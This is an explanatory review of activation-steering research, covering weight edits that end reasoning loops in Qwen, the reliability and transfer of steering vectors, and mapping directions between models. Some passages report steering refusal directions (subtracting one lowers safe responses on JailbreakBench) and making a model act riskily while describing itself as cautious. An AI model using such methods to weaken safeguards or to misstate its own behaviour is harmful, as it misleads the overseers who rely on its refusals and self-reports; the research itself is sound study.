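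In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran the texts through Qwen and subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. This difference of means, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction, v.

Astra then edited the down projection W in layers 15 and 19, the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. If x is the list of neuron activations for one token, the MLP adds Wx to the residual stream. Now suppose someone adds to W the matrix a v uᵀ, where a is a number and u is a list with one entry per neuron. The entry of v uᵀ in row i and column j is vᵢuⱼ, so multiplying it by x gives v times the sum of all the uⱼxⱼ, which is u · x. The edited layer therefore adds

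(W + a v uᵀ) x = W x + a (u · x) v

The first term is what the layer added before. The second is a steering vector with a fixed direction, v, and a strength, a (u · x), that depends on the neurons' activations at that token. Storing this vector in the weights does not change its effect on the residual stream.

Astra's edit sets a to −6. For 64 chosen neurons in each layer, uⱼ is v · wⱼ, where wⱼ is neuron j's output vector. For all other neurons, uⱼ is zero. So u · x equals s, the total amount that the chosen neurons write along the loop direction v. After the edit they write s − 6s = −5s, so a push toward looping becomes a push away from it that is five times as strong. With a = −1 they would write nothing along v, which is the "remove" edit applied to a few neurons' output instead of the whole activation.

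Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that s in layer 15 averaged 0.098 on looping traces and 0.063 on finished ones. By the formula, the edit adds about −0.59 along v on looping traces and −0.38 on finished ones, so it is stronger on loops but also affects reasoning that was going well.

Astra settled on these numbers by trial and error. According to Barry, these were its results on practice problems:

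| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every neuron, a = −1 | 33% |
| Every neuron, a = −2 | 43% |
| Every neuron, a = −3 | 48% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, a = −6 | 55% |

The weak result for a random direction shows that v matters. u matters too, because it determines when the edit pushes. ZhiW and co-authors improved on Astra's edit by training u and keeping v fixed. Barry instead looked for a u that pushes strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones, a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. His version needed only eight neurons per layer. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses only one neuron. Its edit sets u to zero for every neuron except neuron 507, so layer 23 subtracts a fixed vector in proportion to that neuron's activation.

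The next table compares accuracy on MATH-500, on the easier maths problems of GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Edit | Tested by | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takehi and colleagues | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 |
| Astra's edit | Takehi and colleagues | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Astra's edit | Barry | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Eight neurons per layer, Astra's direction | Barry | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
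| Eight neurons per layer, direction from Qwen's own traces | Barry | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

ZhiW and co-authors report that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. In Barry's comparison, the advantage was only about four points on the maths tests, and there was none on IFEval.

These gains are also possible without the loop direction. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which edited the output instead of the middle layers. It rescaled the final activations, which makes the choice of each token more random, and changed the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that closes the reasoning. The edits raised MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7% to 58.1%. Rescaling alone raised it to between 20.9% and 22.1%, so some of the loops ended simply because tokens were chosen more randomly.

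### Did Qwen reason better?

According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit can remove whatever stops a model from using a skill, but cannot add a skill the model never had. They had also let Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Gemma's score barely changed. Kundu got the same result with Claude. But Gemma is a different and much smaller model, so it might have failed to improve for other reasons.

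Syed provides a better test on Qwen itself. With reasoning switched off, unedited Qwen gets 41.0% on MATH-500. The 7.9% therefore understated how much maths the model could do, and most of the forty-point gain only brings it back to what it could manage without a reasoning trace. With reasoning off, there were no loops for Astra's edit to end, and the edit did not help. The edited model scored 37.2%, slightly lower than the unedited model, though the difference could be chance.

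Even so, ending the loops seems to raise the score above its old level. With reasoning on and the full token limit, Syed measured 52.1% for Astra's edit, counting only finished answers. The sampling settings differed from the 41.0% run, but some of the gap is probably because long reasoning helps when the model can complete it.

Syed also trained small edits to Qwen by gradient descent on the model's own correct answers. One edit changed four columns of weights in the first three layers and acted almost like a constant steering vector. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model solved 11.5% of 96 problems, the edited model solved 42.7%, and the unedited model with three fixed vectors added solved 45.8%. Steering against looping can therefore work even when its strength does not depend on the input.

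The trained edits and Astra's have different weaknesses. With the full token limit, a trained edit of 1,398 weights closed its reasoning in 88% of answers but was right in only 52% of those. Astra's edit closed 68% and was right in 77% of those, though its higher accuracy may only mean that the problems it finished were easier. When Syed added a larger trained edit at half strength to Astra's, the model closed 92% of its answers and got 62.2% of all problems right. Compared with Astra's edit alone, it did better on 135 problems and worse on 54. Syed suggests that Astra's part improves the reasoning and the trained part makes the model stop once it is done. The results fit this explanation no better than the possibility that both parts only help the model to finish.

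The experiments clearly show that directions can control visible habits, and that they can improve answers when a habit was preventing the model from answering at all. None shows that a direction makes the individual steps of an argument more sound. Testing this would require having both models continue from the same unfinished solution, at a point where neither is looping, and having someone grade the next step.

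Syed ran the unedited model over traces that an edited model had finished. In 94% of them, the unedited model gave a probability above one half to closing the reasoning at the same point. Qwen could apparently already end its reasoning once it was finished, and the edit helped it reach that point. But "stops looping" describes the trained edits only on maths. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Qwen closed its reasoning in 36 of 164 answers with the larger edit, compared with 61 when unedited.

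## Does a direction work the same way from prompt to prompt?

Most steering results are averages over many prompts. Suppose a formality vector raises a formality score by 2 points on 70 emails and lowers it by 1 point on another 30. The average gain of 1.1 points doesn't show that the vector made some emails less formal. Researchers have to measure the effect on each prompt to find such cases, and then repeat the test on prompts unlike the ones that produced the vector.

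### Measuring the effect on each prompt

An early warning came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards. Every question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each question x, they computed

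m(x) = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

They did this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability. If m rises from 1.0 to 1.8 as the coefficient goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.8. If m falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the slope is −0.4, and Tan and colleagues call the question "anti-steerable".

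For several behaviours, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also lower m slightly on about half the questions, so a share near one half does not alone show that a vector does harm. But for some behaviours the slopes formed two separate clusters, one below zero, so the same vector had real but opposite effects on different questions.

The answer letters explained part of this variation. The training examples used A and B equally often for the behaviour, but many vectors still worked better when one particular letter stood for it. That letter was B for a vector about accepting changes to the model's goals and A for one about self-awareness. In other datasets, most of the variation had no known cause.

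Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts were usually easy to steer on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.694 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, not the size of the effects, which shrank on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors also tended to carry over better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though this relationship was weak. This is a drawback because people mostly steer a model toward things it would not otherwise do.

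### Better training prompts

Braun and colleagues compared seven formats for the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors steered about equally well on average. Depending on the format, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions. That share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%, which suggests that the training prompts are not the main cause of the failures.

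Braun's longer thesis, posted in February 2026, compares steering vectors produced from different formats. For many pairs of formats, steering success across the 36 behaviours had a correlation above 0.8, so the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer with either format. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore have similar success rates but fail on different prompts. If they share a name, users can infer from it roughly how often steering will work, but not on which prompts.

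Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix it. The obvious improvements to the prompts made little difference, but testing seven prompt formats on one model is not enough to rule out that better data would help.

### Two predictors of reliability

Braun and colleagues also looked for signs in the training activations that a steering vector would be reliable. One sign is how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction. For each pair of examples, let dᵢ be the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it. The steering vector v is the average of all the dᵢ, and the agreement is the average cosine similarity between v and each dᵢ.

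Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and one behaviour gives the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with each of them, so the agreement is 0.8. Another behaviour gives (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). Their average is (0.5, 0), the cosines are 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.6, and the agreement is 0.1. For half of these pairs, the average vector points away from the change it is supposed to produce.

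Every difference in the example has length 5, but one steering vector has length 4 and the other 0.5, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out. Braun found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

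Braun added every vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement received a smaller push, which alone would produce smaller effects. Low agreement also went with a larger share of questions moving the wrong way. This finding is more informative, because lengthening a small push would not normally reverse its effect.

The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along v. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two class averages and computes

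d′ = |mean with − mean without| / √((variance with + variance without) / 2)

Suppose the examples with a behaviour fall at 4, 5 and 6 on this line and those without it at 0, 1 and 2. The means are 5 and 1, each variance is 2/3, and d′ is 4.9. If the examples fall at 1, 5 and 9 and at −3, 1 and 5 instead, the means are the same but the classes overlap, and d′ is 1.2. The steering vector is identical in both cases because it depends only on the means. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher d′ tended to have larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

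Neither number can be used as a universal score. Formats with instructions or worked examples produced much higher agreement than the plain format, but their vectors steered no better. The differences may agree partly because each contains the signal of a modified prompt, as with the vectors for metacognitive traits. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but not for choosing a format.

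*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, from September 2026, extends the evidence to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 sets of questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor of steerability is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two classes. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model, and it held after controlling for the layer and the set of questions. Agreement predicted steerability nearly as well. However, the ratio also depends on the vector's length, so if the vectors kept their natural lengths, part of the correlation may again reflect the size of the push.

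The same study offers an explanation, based on artificial activations with a known true direction. The higher the signal-to-noise ratio, the closer the difference of means tended to be to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low ratio would then suggest that the vector is far from the true direction. In real models, it could also mean that the behaviour has no single direction.

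### Which behaviours steer well

These predictors come from multiple-choice questions. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) instead compared 50 behaviours in open-ended text from Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the intended behaviour. The table compares steering with a prompt that told the same model whom or what to imitate.

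| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style were uneven. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

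Bas and Novak think steering works for dispositions that the model already has and fails where it needs specific knowledge. This seems reasonable, because a constant push can make every sentence more agreeable, but a convincing imitation of Marie Curie has to mention radium in one sentence and Warsaw in another. However, the scores compare steered text with prompted text, not with ordinary responses, so they don't measure how much steering changed. A chatbot is usually agreeable already, so a vector that did nothing could still get a high score for agreeableness.

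Steering also produced much less relevant and coherent text than prompting. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0, against about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. The incoherence may have inflated some of the apparent successes. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but a judge might give a high hallucination score to text that is merely confused.

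Bas and Novak also found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success (a correlation of −0.045). This may not contradict the studies of multiple-choice questions, because Bas and Novak measured only the gap between the two groups, without dividing it by the spread. In the d′ example, the gap is 4 in both the clean case and the overlapping one, so their measure would be the same for both. They also predicted the final score, not the change due to steering. We don't yet know whether d′ or the signal-to-noise ratio predicts success in open-ended text.

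### Language vectors and random controls

A vector can improve results for reasons unrelated to its name. This is easy to test with languages. If the "German" vector helps through something specific to German, the French vector should help less and a random one hardly at all. Kirtane and Huang (2026) ran this comparison in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*.

They gave models six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. The language vector is the mean activation for examples in that language minus the mean for the same examples in English. Adding it, usually to the activations of the English examples, is meant to make them work more like examples in the question's language. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy over 12 languages on MGSM, a set of school maths problems.

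| Vector added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01 |
| The language's own vector | 65.87 |
| Vector of the nearest language | 63.59 |
| Random vector of the same length | 62.43 |
| Vector of the most distant language | 62.10 |

Steering with the language's own vector gained 4.86 points. Steering with a random vector gained 1.42, or 29% of that, and Kirtane and Huang attribute the remaining 3.44 points to the correct direction. A stricter comparison is with the nearest language's vector, which gained 2.58 points. That leaves 2.28 points, a little under half the gain, specific to the language the vector is named after.

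The smaller differences are uncertain. The scores imply 84 test questions per language, so one answer changes a language's score by 1.2 points. German got only one more answer right with the French vector (76.19%) than with its own (75.00%). "Nearest" refers only to the angle between vectors. For Basque, which has no close relatives, the nearest vector was Swahili's, and adding it lowered accuracy from 32.14% to 29.76%.

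A random vector may help because the experimenters tuned the layer, coefficient and token positions for every vector, trying up to 96 combinations. They tuned on separate questions, but could still find a setting where a disturbance happened to help. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, random vectors reached 63.37% and language vectors 64.31%, up from 61.38% without steering. Random vectors achieved about two thirds of the language vectors' gain, even though they had length 1 and were not matched to the language vectors' length.

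Kirtane and Huang also applied vectors from one task to another, this time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MSVAMP is another set of maths problems. A task's unsteered score varies from pair to pair because each pair of tasks shares different languages.

| Vector from | Tested on | No vector | Vector from the tested task | Vector from the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | MGSM | 73.64 | 76.53 | 77.04 |
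| MGSM | XNLI | 75.19 | 75.92 | 75.96 |
| MSVAMP | MGSM | 71.69 | 74.34 | 72.22 |
| MGSM | MSVAMP | 75.18 | 76.68 | 75.18 |
| XNLI | MSVAMP | 76.05 | 77.63 | 75.83 |
| MSVAMP | XNLI | 75.19 | 75.92 | 74.04 |

Vectors transferred between MGSM and XNLI with no loss, but the other four transfers lost most or all of the gain, and two made the model perform worse than it did without steering. The poor transfer between the two sets of maths problems is odd. If the vectors encoded only the language, the task they came from should hardly matter. One possible reason for the poor transfers is that the experimenters kept the settings chosen for the tested task's own vector, which may not have suited a vector of a different length.

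The vectors do contain information about languages. When Kirtane and Huang computed them all from the same translated sentences, the Hindi vector was closest to the Urdu one, and the Catalan vector to the Galician one. A name like "the German vector" therefore fairly describes where a vector came from, but the language information explains only part of the improvement in accuracy: much of the gain on MGSM and perhaps a third of the gain on XNLI.

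### What a model says and what it does

A change of prompt can also change what is being measured. For example, a questionnaire about risk measures what a model says, while a gambling game measures what it chooses. Kocielnik and colleagues found in October 2026 that largely separate directions control the two, so a vector named "risk-taking" may not affect both. They tested nine ways of making such a vector, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

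The models played two games from psychology in which a player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for more reward, at the risk of losing it. They also answered two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. The experimenters added and subtracted each vector, measured how much the answer probabilities changed, and compared this with the changes from random vectors. They counted an effect if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table counts combinations of method, model and test.

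| Source of the vector | Changed play | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or of personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | typically no more than random |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played the card game, even when applied more strongly. Only the instruction vectors seemed to change both. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" is also about quantity. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for quantities, wording and answer format from these vectors, only 32% of their effect on play remained. This correction may remove too much, since taking more risk in the game means turning over more cards.

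The vectors that changed play were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description. Vectors of one kind kept 92% to 102% of their effect after the part they shared with the other kind was removed.

The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, which is evidence against calling them the true risk-taking direction. The experimenters made them by sorting card layouts into two groups, according to how many cards the model expected to turn over, and taking the difference between the groups. A model will probably turn over more cards when a layout looks safe, so the vectors may represent "this layout is safe" rather than a taste for danger. That would explain why they had so little effect in the other game and on the questionnaires.

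Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector that changes play with one that changes self-description. When the vectors had matching signs, play and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the signs were opposite, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone could therefore make a model play more recklessly while describing itself as more cautious.

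The label "risk-taking" is too broad for any of these vectors. "Self-reported risk-taking" fits the ones derived from descriptions, and "cards turned over" fits the ones from the card game until someone shows that they work elsewhere. Like "stated confidence", these labels name what was measured. The broader label would be justified if a vector changed the results of both games and the questionnaires, even after cues such as quantity were removed, but none of the nine methods produced such a vector.

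## Can a direction found in one model be used in another?

Copying a steering vector from one model into another will usually fail, because the two models' activations can differ in length and their axes need not correspond. Each activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and 5,120 in Phi-4. Even two models that do exactly the same calculations could order their axes differently, so that the cheerfulness direction is (3, 4, 0) in one and (0, 3, 4) in the other. The cosine similarity between these two vectors, 0.48, is meaningless because it compares unrelated axes.

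Angles within one model are more informative. If stretching one axis could be undone elsewhere in the model, the angle between its vectors for "dog" and "puppy" would be arbitrary too. Murphy and Brostow prove that the usual normalisation step, which divides each activation by its length before a layer processes it, rules this out. Stretching one axis changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo all of these changes. The next layer can undo rotating, mirroring or evenly scaling the whole space, but these changes preserve angles. Researchers can therefore compare the angles between vectors in two models, even though they cannot compare the vectors directly.

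### Extracting again or carrying across

The usual way to steer several models is to extract the direction separately in each one. The confidence experiments, for example, steered Olmo, Qwen and R1 Distill with vectors computed from each model's own activations. This approach requires only that the extraction method work in every model. It doesn't show whether confidence has the same position relative to other concepts in each of them.

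Transferring a vector between models is a harder test. The researcher takes a trait's vector from a source model, converts it with a map, and adds the result to a receiving model that has processed no examples of the trait. The researcher has to fit the map on other material, because fitting it on examples of the trait would amount to extracting the vector again. If the converted vector works, the researcher doesn't need labelled examples for the receiving model, and the result suggests that the trait has a similar relation to other concepts in both models. The natural comparison is with a vector extracted from the receiving model in the usual way.

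### Three kinds of map

One way to fit a map is least squares. The researcher runs the same texts or words through both models and gets pairs of vectors, xᵢ from the source and yᵢ from the receiver. The map is the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

W has a row for each number in the receiver's activations and a column for each number in the source's, so the two models' activations can differ in length. The second term, which some researchers leave out, discourages large entries in W. W can rotate the space, stretch it along some axes and slant it.

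A more restricted map can only rotate or mirror. Finding the best such map is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The researcher adds up the matrices yᵢxᵢᵀ and factors the total into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, written USVᵀ. Leaving out the stretch S gives the map R = UVᵀ. If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, R preserves lengths and angles only within a subspace that the two models can share, and it discards the rest.

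Suppose each activation in both models is a vector of two numbers. A researcher knows the vectors for "dog" and "car" in both models, but knows the vector for "puppy" only in the first.

| Word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| car | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| puppy | (4, 3) | ? |

The rotation that carries "dog" and "car" across has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). For "puppy" it predicts

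(0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3, 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3) = (0, 5)

If the second model's own vector for "puppy" turned out to be (1.4, 4.8), the prediction would have a cosine of 0.96 with it.

The rotation and the least-squares map can both look good on the two words used to fit them, so only new words, such as the third, can show which is better. Least squares without the penalty can fit any two words exactly here, because W has four entries and the two words supply four equations. If "car" were (−8, 6) in the second model, twice as long, the best rotation would stay the same and still predict (0, 5) for "puppy", but least squares would stretch one axis and predict (−2.4, 6.8).

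The third method avoids fitting a matrix between the two models. It describes a direction by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. With "dog" and "car" as the anchors, "puppy" is (0.8, 0.6) in the first model. To rebuild the direction in the second model, the researcher scales that model's anchor vectors to length 1 and adds them up with these weights:

0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0, 1)

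This exactly matches the direction that the rotation found, because the two anchors are at right angles. Real anchors overlap, so the rebuilt vector leans toward whatever many of them have in common. For example, if the list contained "dog" twice, the vector for "puppy" would be closer to "dog".

### One rotation for thousands of words

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow compared the arrangement of J-lens vectors, which they call the J-space, across 45 language, vision and multimodal models. The 23 language models came from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3) and had between 160 million and 32 billion parameters.

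Before fitting any map, they tested whether the language models arrange words in similar ways. For each model, they made a table of the cosine similarities between the vectors of every pair of words in a list of 1,456. They then compared the tables between models using centred kernel alignment, a score that is about 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for tables that match up to a constant factor. Between models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. With the words shuffled, the score was 0.002.

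Much of this agreement comes from the models' output vocabularies. Every J-lens vector starts from a row of the unembedding matrix, and those rows alone gave a score of 0.64. Models with a trained unembedding matrix but random layers scored 0.57. The learned layers therefore account for some of the 0.78, but not most of it. The score was still 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed the influence of statistics about which words occur together, so those statistics explain little of the agreement.

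They next fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, none of which shared a stem with the first set. Across 56 pairings of 17 models, they steered the receiving model with a vector rotated from the other and checked whether the intended word became the most likely of 2,500 candidates. In the middle layers it did in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for least squares and 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the rotation's averages were all above 96%.

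A vector for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". To test this, the experimenters recorded how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector each changed the probabilities of the other 2,499 words, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
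| Rotation, after evening out each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Least squares with penalty | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The headline result is that a rotation keeps 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. This figure is 0.72 divided by 0.78, and it compares the patterns of side effects rather than the strength of the steering. The middle row of the table suggests that the models differ mainly by a rotation and in how widely activations spread along each axis.

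Each push was very strong, about as long as a typical activation's distance from the average activation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steered text was already breaking down at pushes well below the average length of an activation. Murphy and Brostow measured word probabilities on fixed passages and did not have the steered models write anything. Their results are good evidence that the rotated vectors point the right way, but not that steering at this strength would produce readable text.

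Better maps cannot remove every difference between models. When two models from different families were each steered with their own vector for the same word, the side effects on other words had a correlation of only about 0.45. So even a perfect copy of "the dog direction" would change other words differently in the two models.

### From text to images

The same method works, to varying degrees, between language models and models that process images. In one test, Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated the result into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures, and added it to the model's representation of a dog photo. Qwen3-VL-2B then reported an elephant.

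The vector's effect depended on where they added it. When they steered only one half of a pair of photos placed side by side, Qwen3-VL named the new object for that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used Qwen3-VL's own vector. They also asked about properties, such as whether the object was alive or had wheels. On questions where the two objects differ, the steered answers matched those for a real photo of the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. But the vector also made Qwen3-VL name the new object on 26% of plain grey images, so it was not changing only what the model read from the photo.

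Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could explain why the spaces match. For a stricter test, the experimenters used 19 image classifiers trained without any text to sort photos into 1,000 numbered classes. Rotated vectors from language models raised the odds of the intended class relative to the others about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, that was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the rotated vectors conveyed the general category better than the exact object. Vectors transferred from classifiers to language models were about as weak, with 20% of the effect of the language model's own vector.

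Image encoders from the DINO series, which learn from images without labels, did not fit the pattern. With a simple classifier added on top, their J-spaces matched those of language models less well than the J-spaces of the same encoders with random layers did. Their ordinary activations did match those of language models. Two models can therefore represent similar things but differ in how a push changes their output, which is what steering depends on.

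### Ten behaviours and 300 anchors

Words are a convenient test because every language model has vectors for them. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) tested ten directions closer to the traits people usually want to steer, including refusal, sentiment, sycophancy and mathematics. They used one instruction-tuned model from each of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families.

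Their 300 anchors are prompts from 15 public benchmarks. For each model they recorded the activation at the last token of every anchor prompt, subtracted the average and scaled the results to length 1. If Â is the matrix with these vectors as its rows, a direction v of length 1 has the shared coordinates

c = Â v

which is a list of 300 cosine similarities. They extracted v in each source model as a difference of means over 100 pairs of prompts and averaged the coordinates from the source models. For a new model with anchor matrix Â′, the steering vector is

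v′ = Â′ᵀ c

The new model only has to process the anchors. The method loses any part of a direction that isn't a combination of the 300 anchor vectors.

The coordinates for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. The next table gives averages for six of the ten behaviours.

| Behaviour | Among the other four | Gemma with the other four |
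|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Science | 0.57 | −0.08 |

The high figures probably overstate the agreement. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that maximised this similarity. Several of the behaviour directions are also differences between benchmarks. Their "toxicity" direction is the average for toxic online comments minus the average for news stories, so it may partly represent the difference between comments and news. Some anchors come from the same benchmarks as the behaviours, including those that supplied the toxic comments and the maths problems. No prompt appears in both sets, but an anchor can still indicate that a prompt resembles a school maths problem. Sentiment and emotion are cleaner cases because each contrast uses a single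 dataset.

The experimenters also trained classifiers to detect behaviours from the shared coordinates of four models, and tested them on the fifth. Averaged over the four similar families, the classifiers picked the right behaviour out of ten for 83% of prompts. The same problem affects this result, because a classifier could do well by recognising which benchmark a prompt came from. Results were nearly as good with two source models instead of four, or with 75 anchors instead of 300.

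Steering is a better test because the vector has to change what the model writes. Kim and Han built vectors from the other four models and added them to Mistral, using coefficients from −5 to 5. For refusal, they measured the share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe. They did this on one set of requests similar to those used to build the vector and on two other sets.

| Test | Coefficient −5 | 0 | +5 | Change from −5 to +5 | Same change, Mistral's own vector |
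|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar requests | 64% | 81% | 86% | 22 points | 31 points |
| JailbreakBench | 22% | 33% | 65% | 43 points | 44 points |
| XSTest | 54% | 86% | 100% | 46 points | 55 points |

Random vectors changed these rates by 2 to 7 points, so the transferred direction clearly mattered. The largest change, 46 points on XSTest, came mostly from subtracting the vector, since adding it raised the rate by only 14 points, from 86% to 100%. The measure also counts any harmless response as a refusal, even if it is off topic.

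For sentiment and emotion, the transferred vectors had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. For bias, neither the transferred vectors nor Mistral's own produced a steady trend. On maths problems, steering strongly in either direction reduced accuracy from 64% to 4% or less, and a random vector reduced it nearly as much. Of the ten directions, "mathematics" was the most similar between models, but it did not improve a model's maths.

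### Languages, topics and instructions

Studies from 2025 had already found that transfer works better for some concepts than for others. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together models from the same family. A stitch is a matrix plus a fixed offset that converts one model's activations into another's. They trained stitches in both directions on ordinary web text, with a penalty when converting an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

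They then made difference-of-means vectors for the language a model responds in. The table shows how often two sizes of Gemma-2 answered English prompts in the intended language, which almost never happened without steering.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
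| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Transfer tended to work better for languages that are common in web text. The stitch was trained on little Greek or Czech, so the failures in those languages may come from the stitch rather than from how the two models represent them. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the larger model's own vector hardly worked, but the vector transferred from the smaller model did. A model's own vector is therefore a useful standard for judging a transferred one, but not always an upper limit.

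Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, especially from the smaller model to the larger one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. They measured these vectors just after such tokens, at the end of a chat prompt, but trained the stitch on web text without these tokens. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so the original vectors were probably noisy.

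Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Atlas-Alignment* to build one good dictionary of concepts and translate it for every other model. They used a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with labelled features, as the dictionary. To steer Llama toward cats and dogs, they combined the Gemma features with suitable labels and mapped the result into Llama using a rotation fitted on half a million sentences. A steered Llama then told a joke about a cat that joined a band.

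The rotation steered better than four other methods in nearly every setting. At the best strength for each of the ten concepts tested, its average effect was 24% of the possible increase in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, and 85% in Llama with five layers steered at once. In a separate comparison on single layers of Llama, it came within 5.6 points of Llama's own vectors on average. These scores measure only whether the concept appears, so repetitive text about the concept would score well. Also, if a feature in the Gemma dictionary has a misleading label, reusing the feature in another model carries over that label.

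Plain least squares performed badly in Puri and colleagues' tests, but a version with a penalty on large entries did slightly better than the rotation on side effects in Murphy and Brostow's. The penalty may explain the difference. In one of the *Atlas-Alignment* tests, least squares got much worse as the experimenters added more sentences. A rotation has no penalty strength to choose, which makes it easier for two laboratories to build the same map.

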